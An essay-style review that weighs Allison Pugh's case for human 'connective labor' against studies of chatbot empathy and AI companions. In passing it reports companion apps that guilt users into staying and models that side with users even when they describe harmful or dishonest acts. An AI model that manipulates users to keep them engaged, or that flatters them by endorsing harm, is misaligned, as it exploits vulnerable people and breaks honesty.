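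A chatbot also accepts correction. If a user says it has misunderstood, it apologizes at once and tries again, often with a better answer. But it apologizes automatically after every complaint, so its apology is much weaker evidence that anyone cares than the therapist's phone call was. She had kept thinking about the patient after the patient left, and she risked embarrassment by phoning.

Pugh's example ended well, but the boy with the sodas did not come back, so his doctor had no second appointment to put things right. Repair takes a worker who notices the mistake and has time to phone, but Pugh's own research describes doctors who barely have time to look up from the keyboard. Her stories of repair are moving, but they do not show how often it happens.

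### Keeping people on the app

Research by De Freitas, which Harvard D3 describes, also found companion apps that made users feel guilty for leaving or suggested that they were not free to end the conversation. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that companion products can turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design. Pugh similarly told Eisenberg that people trust machines to have their best interests at heart, but that profit-making companies build them and want people to "stay on for hours."

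This is hard to reconcile with another of her points. When engineers added human beings to apps that users kept abandoning, Pugh took it as a sign that the engineers knew how much people motivate each other. But if users drop an app within a week unless a human being is involved, there is little danger that it will hold them for hours.

The most likely explanation is that the technology changed. Pugh's interviews predate ChatGPT, and newer bots can hold some people's attention without help. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) describes Sara Megan Kay, who discovered the companion app Replika in 2021 and started "My Husband, the Replika" the following year. She now also uses other AI tools to talk with her AI husband, Jack, and make pictures of him. The point about retention is therefore weaker now, while the worry about engagement is more serious. Neither retention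 nor engagement shows whether the user feels seen, since people also spend hours at slot machines.

### True by definition

Pugh says that when a machine takes over the work of seeing people, "something else is happening." That is true by her definition, just as a factory-made chair is by definition not handmade. But the factory-made chair may be just as comfortable, so she has to show that the "something else" has different effects.

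Pugh's stories of the hospital patient, the veteran and Willa are good evidence about being seen by a person. Her evidence about being seen by a machine is limited to Barbaro's remark and what engineers told her. She did not follow people who confided in bots to find out whether they gained any dignity or purpose. Experiments have since begun to supply the missing evidence by giving people the same words labeled as coming from a human or an AI.

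Another version of her argument does not depend on effects. Veronica, the coach at the online therapy start-up, told Pugh that many clients asked whether she was a robot. She tried to convince them she wasn't with small talk and the odd detail about herself. A chatbot can now do that too. If it fooled a client, he would feel as good as if Veronica had written to him, until he found out. Then he would probably feel cheated, because he had wanted somebody to know what he was going through, and nobody did. Similarly, if a program wrote you a beautiful letter forgiving you for what you did to your brother, that would not mean your brother had forgiven you.

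I find this the most persuasive form of Pugh's view, and it fits her statement in Time that there is "no human relationship" when half of the encounter is a machine. But if the loss doesn't have to show up in how anyone feels or behaves, no trial could detect it, and a clinic deciding what to buy would not know how much weight to give it. The argument is also weaker for people who were never fooled. Kay told Axios, "We're lonely, not stupid," and said that most people who choose AI companions know exactly what they are getting into.

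A further difficulty is that Pugh ties the yearning to be seen to a particular time and place. She is more cautious than Levy (2025), whose review of her book calls being seen "essential to human functioning and community". Pugh points out that the word "empathy" dates only from the early twentieth century, and that one culture compares people who are too easy to read to a papaya, because anyone can tell from the outside how ripe it is.

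But if the wish to be seen by other people is a product of history, it can also change. Children who grow up confiding in chatbots may come to want something else, and it is not obvious that they would be missing anything. Pugh can answer that Americans have the wish now, and that going unrecognized hurts in a culture that prizes recognition. That answer is enough to justify protecting human care today, but it is harder to reconcile with her remark to Human Centered that seeing one another is "what makes us human."

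### People whom carers misjudge

Pugh says that some of the strongest criticism she hears comes from marginalized and disadvantaged people, who often feel shame when they visit a doctor or teacher. She acknowledged to CoGenerate that friction between people can do harm, and that those who look for a place without judgment may have been hurt before. She responds that everyone has to learn to manage friction while staying connected.

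That is hardest for the people whom others have treated worst. Someone whom several doctors have misjudged has good reason to expect the same from the next one. According to Axios, Kay had looked to other people for years without success before she found Replika, so advice to try people first would have come late.

A person who leaves a prejudiced doctor for a chatbot may meet some of the same prejudice there. A Brookings article cites a Stanford-led study which warned that chatbots used in place of therapists can reinforce stigma and encourage delusions.

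Pugh's alternative is better human care, with enough time for a teacher to find out why a girl like Pamela does not speak. That would prevent a lot of misrecognition, but it will come too late for many people who need help now. A private questionnaire could help patients who cannot bring themselves to say something aloud. It would not have helped the boy, because his doctor already knew about the soda. He needed the doctor to put it differently, or to phone his mother that evening and ask what she, the doctor, had got wrong.

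## Studies of chatbot empathy and AI companions, 2023 to 2026

On 2 November 2025, Pugh warned medical educators in San Antonio about "the hype machine that is coming out of Silicon Valley." According to the AAMC, the hype included a promise that AI would be more empathetic than humans, and Pugh said such promises would go largely unfulfilled. The only argument the AAMC reports is her prediction about patient loads, which has no bearing on empathy. The AAMC mentions no study that she disputed.

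Pugh accepts that people can feel seen by a machine, so her position is compatible with chatbots scoring well. She also distrusts measurement. When an interviewer asked how a clinician could measure the value of connection, she replied, "The domination of metrics is a symptom of our pathology." She was talking about how hospitals are run, so applying her remark to a five-point empathy scale is an inference. Her definition of connective labor suggests more specific objections to the studies, but those are also inferences from her theory, and she did not make them in San Antonio.

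### Doctors and therapists against ChatGPT

John Ayers and colleagues published the best-known comparison of chatbot and physician replies in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2023. They had ChatGPT answer 195 questions that verified physicians had already answered on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where the public asks medical questions. Licensed health professionals then compared the replies without knowing who had written which. They made 585 evaluations, three per question, and preferred ChatGPT in 78.6% of them, according to Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht's *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026). The evaluators judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies to be empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

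The physicians' median reply had 52 words and ChatGPT's had 211. Quartz attributes ChatGPT's advantage to this difference and says the doctors wrote less because they had patients to see. Length does seem to matter. In a later study of plastic surgery questions, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher for empathy than the clinicians' replies, but its brief replies did not clearly score higher.

ChatGPT's extra words may also have been worth reading. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the Reddit comparison with a large online sample and analyzed the wording of the replies. ChatGPT validated people more, praised them more for seeking help, wrote more about feelings and seemed less hurried than the doctors. A doctor giving free advice to a stranger has little reason to write like that. As in Bickmore's study of the virtual nurse, people were comparing an unhurried program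 with a human who had little time for them.

Hurry is a less convincing explanation for the result of *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025), in which 13 experts, most of them experienced in couple therapy, had a month to answer nine imaginary couples' problems each. The experts knew they were competing against ChatGPT, and they voted for the best of one another's answers. A panel of 830 Americans then read replies to 18 such problems. They could rarely tell which replies ChatGPT had written, and they generally rated its replies higher on qualities such as empathy. ChatGPT had some help, though, because its instructions described those qualities in detail and the researchers picked the best of its attempts.

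*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, 13 of which favored AI. Across the 13 studies with usable data, AI's pooled advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale.

Both exceptions came from dermatology. In one, physicians rated dermatologists' replies as more empathetic than ChatGPT's, and lay readers tended to agree, though the difference in their ratings was not clear. In the other, dermatologists used more empathetic language overall than Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2, but the model's replies expressed compassion more often. Two studies are too few to show that dermatologists differ from other doctors in this respect.

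The direction of the pooled result is more trustworthy than its size. Howcroft and colleagues judged six of the 15 studies to have a serious risk of bias. Fourteen used unvalidated measures, often a single question. In the remaining study, which used an established questionnaire, ChatGPT beat neurologists by only 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50.

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with physicians' replies on Reddit. The physicians again received more negative ratings for empathy than the models, though GPT-5 did worse than Gemini.

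### What one reply leaves out

Most of these raters were not the people who had asked the questions. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 64 patients rated empathy out of 5, giving ChatGPT an average of 4.18 and physicians 2.70. But Howcroft and colleagues class those patients as proxies, or stand-ins for the people who needed the answers.

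A randomized trial in the same review came closer to the conditions of a real clinic. Software transcribed what patients said, and they heard the chatbot's reply as audio after a person had checked it for safety. Raters found the system more empathetic than reception nurses. However, they scored written transcripts, which left out tone of voice, and the scores did not include whether the patients themselves felt understood.

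A rating of one written reply measures whether a reader thinks the words express understanding, not whether the person it addresses felt understood or whether the reply was right about them. In Pugh's terms, the rating covers the reflection but not the other person's chance to correct it. A panel that read only the session in which the Veterans Affairs therapist misread her patient would have marked her down without seeing the phone call that put things right.

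Quartz cites work by Christoph Flückiger and colleagues, who pooled 295 studies of more than 30,000 patients and found that the bond between therapist and patient was one of the most consistent predictors of successful treatment. This doesn't prove that the bond causes recovery, because patients who are getting better may warm to their therapists. It also doesn't show that a chatbot can't form such a bond. A study of single replies can't test either possibility, because the bond develops over many sessions.

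Some of the chatbots' warmth may also be agreement with the user. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested 11 leading models and found that the models took the user's side 49% more often than people did, even when the user described something dishonest or harmful. A single agreeable answer made people more certain that they were right. A reader might well rate such an answer as highly empathetic, though a couples therapist might consider it a mistake.

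The chatbots' advantage probably extends beyond single paragraphs. Hatch and colleagues describe earlier work in which five relationship therapists read a whole session conducted by an AI. They rated it highly on a dozen therapeutic skills, and only two guessed that the therapist was a machine. A full session gives a listener several chances to misread someone and recover, but it is still much shorter than the months Pugh's practitioners spent getting to know their clients.

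### The same words under two labels

Comparing a doctor's reply with a chatbot's mixes the effect of the words with the effect of who wrote them. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, separated the two in nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but some participants believed that another participant was answering, while others believed that an AI was.

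People found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a human had written them, by 0.34 standard deviations in the first study. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with a different model and 272 people and found a difference of 0.47.

In Zhao's replication, the label made no clear difference to how well people thought the other party understood them, but it made a larger difference to whether they thought the other party shared their feelings and cared. This fits the idea that understanding is the easiest of Pugh's three benefits for a machine to provide.

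These experiments are good evidence that people value human attention, but they also pose a problem for the claim that its effects require a human. No human was paying attention to either group, yet participants still got the extra comfort when a false label led them to believe that a person, not a program, was responding.

Pugh could reply that the false label is the problem. An honest company has to tell its customers that they are talking to a machine, so in practice only a human carer can give them the belief that a person is replying. This is a fair defense of human carers, but it depends on what patients suspect as well as what they are told. Rubin and colleagues found that the more people thought AI had helped with a reply labeled "human", the less empathetic they found it. Zhao did not clearly find this, perhaps because her sample was smaller. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI)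 "Empathy"?*, the highest empathy ratings went to ChatGPT replies that readers believed a physician had written. A clinic could act on that result by having a chatbot write the letters and a doctor sign them. Howcroft and colleagues mention a report that one in five British general practitioners already uses generative AI for tasks such as patient correspondence.

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than human replies even when they knew who had written each one. Some of the human replies came from trained crisis responders.

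Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. Participants then picked a reply from one of two accurately labeled decks, "HUMAN" or "AI". In three studies, they chose the human deck between 57% and 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and more likely to make them feel heard. The gap in ratings was about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale in the second study, but only about 0.2 in the third, which used human replies chosen for their quality.

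According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, one common explanation for the preference is that human empathy takes time and effort. Wenger's participants, however, thought the AI had put more effort into its replies. If people choose human empathy for the effort behind it, they do not seem to detect that effort in the text. They may want something the ratings didn't measure, as Pugh would expect, or they may choose what is familiar. The preference is real but mild, since at 57%, someone with 20 choices would pick the human 11 or 12 times.

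### What happens to people who use companions

Pugh's claims about dignity and purpose concern what happens to people over time, so studies of AI companions come closer to testing those claims. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, in August 2026. Companionship was the main reason for using the service for 12% of users, but about half described their chatbot as something like a friend, companion or romantic partner.

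People who used the chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being. Among those who named companionship as their main purpose, the gap was wider for people who disclosed more about themselves. Among everyone else, people who disclosed more reported very slightly higher well-being. The link with disclosure was unclear when the researchers instead identified companionship from how people described the relationship, so it needs confirming.

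In Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), Diyi Yang, who led the research, said that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI." Her survey cannot show that AI made them lonelier because, as her team points out, unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a companion and confide in it. The chat transcripts that 237 users donated make this quite plausible. In those transcripts, 18% of the conversations with a lot of disclosure involved suicidal thoughts, and people who write about suicide were presumably unhappy before they opened the app. The finding is a reason to worry about who confides in these products, even if the products did not cause the unhappiness.

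Following people over time helps a little in separating cause from effect. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people seemed more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and doing so may have made them lonelier. But something else, such as a divorce, could have led to both the chatbot use and the later loneliness.

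In an experiment reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked randomly chosen French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the other participants carried on as usual. The study had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The people who talked to AI enjoyed the conversations, but they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the others. They also ate more dinners alone and saw less of their friends and family.

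This is strong evidence that the daily assignment did harm on average, but weaker evidence that the harm came from talking to a machine. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that the conversations may prolong rumination, but talking to a cousin about one's problems every day for a month might do that too. The control group, like the waitlist group in the Therabot trial, did nothing new, so the experiment did not test whether a human listener would have done better. Participants also may not have wanted the conversations they were assigned.

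Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, did include human listeners. They assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen first-year student, some texted a chatbot called Sam that the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It fell by about 2% among those who texted Sam, the same as among those who kept the journal.

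UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. This is probably the best evidence Pugh could cite against the rating studies, because Sam still did less to ease loneliness. Li's explanation resembles Pugh's account of connective labor as something two people do together. Students were more likely to return a human partner's care, and Li thinks giving support helps people feel they matter.

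But the students may have become less lonely simply because they had made a friend on campus, whatever the texts said. According to Metko, the human pairs met in person at the start, and as fellow first-years they could also have lunch together. Researchers could isolate the effect of human attention by comparing a peer whom students never meet with a bot that students believe is a peer. This would combine Rubin's method with Li's, but it would require deceiving lonely teenagers for two weeks.

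Other experiments had results favorable to the bots. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by De Freitas and colleagues, found that AI companions eased loneliness as much as interacting with another person. Knowledge at Wharton describes one test in which people felt less lonely after 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic bot, and another in which participants talked to one every day for a week.

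Timing may explain most of the conflict. A chat can make someone feel less lonely that evening without giving them anyone to spend time with later. Similarly, students in Li's study who talked to Sam were in a less negative mood afterward than those who kept a journal, but were no less lonely after two weeks. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, warned that the findings do not show that chatbots make people lonelier. She also thinks chatbots could help people who have fewer chances than students to meet others, such as isolated older adults.

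### The case for empathic AI

The psychologist Paul Bloom had long argued that human empathy is a poor guide to who needs help, because people feel more of it for those close to them than for strangers. In 2024, he published "In Praise of Empathic AI" with Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and Jason D'Cruz. "In Praise of Empathic AI" accepts that a machine feels nothing but argues that its expressions of empathy could still improve people's lives. Cameron and Inzlicht restate the case with Wenger. On this view, the important question is whether the recipient feels cared for and comforted. A machine does not tire of listening, and it can reach people who have nobody else.

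Pugh agrees with some of the premises. Her interviews include accounts of exhausted doctors and of patients shamed by their carers. But Bloom's group starts from how the recipient feels, while Pugh also counts the effects on the worker and on the society around them. An experiment on recipients can test the part of the dispute about recipients, but it cannot settle which effects should count.

Folk's *Is a good bot better than a mediocre human?* provides some of the best support for Bloom's side. In four studies, 1,201 people shared good news with a partner they believed to be a chatbot or a human. A highly responsive chatbot was more rewarding than a less responsive human. That may be the relevant comparison for a patient whose doctor never looks up from the keyboard.

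Bloom later became more worried. In a 2025 essay for *The New Yorker*, he argued that the pain of loneliness is useful because it pushes people to seek company and to notice when they are driving others away. An AI companion that always takes their side, he argued, could dull that pain without fixing its cause. Desmond Ong, one of Rubin's co-authors, similarly worries about what he calls "emotional offloading", in which people who take every problem to an AI may never learn to handle one themselves.

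The French experiment supports only half of Bloom's worry. People saw less of their friends, but their loneliness rose, so the conversations had not numbed it. If that result holds up, AI companions may not even dull loneliness, at least for people who did not ask for one.

Bloom made an exception for people with little prospect of human company, such as some of the very old, and thought it would be cruel to deny them an AI companion. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot program in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Unless the program also followed similar people who didn't use the chatbot, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the chatbot. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, told Fortune that such a companion is "not nothing," though it would not replace the richness of human relationships.

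Pugh is more receptive to using AI to train people who provide care. She told AAMC that letting students practice hard conversations with it is "not a terrible idea." Some evidence supports a similar use. Hatch and colleagues describe an AI assistant that suggested improvements to volunteers' messages on a mental health support platform. Raters judged 63.3% of the messages written with its help to be at least as empathetic as those people wrote alone. A human still reads the help-seeker's message, but Rubin's findings suggest the reply may seem less warm if the help-seeker suspects AI helped write it.
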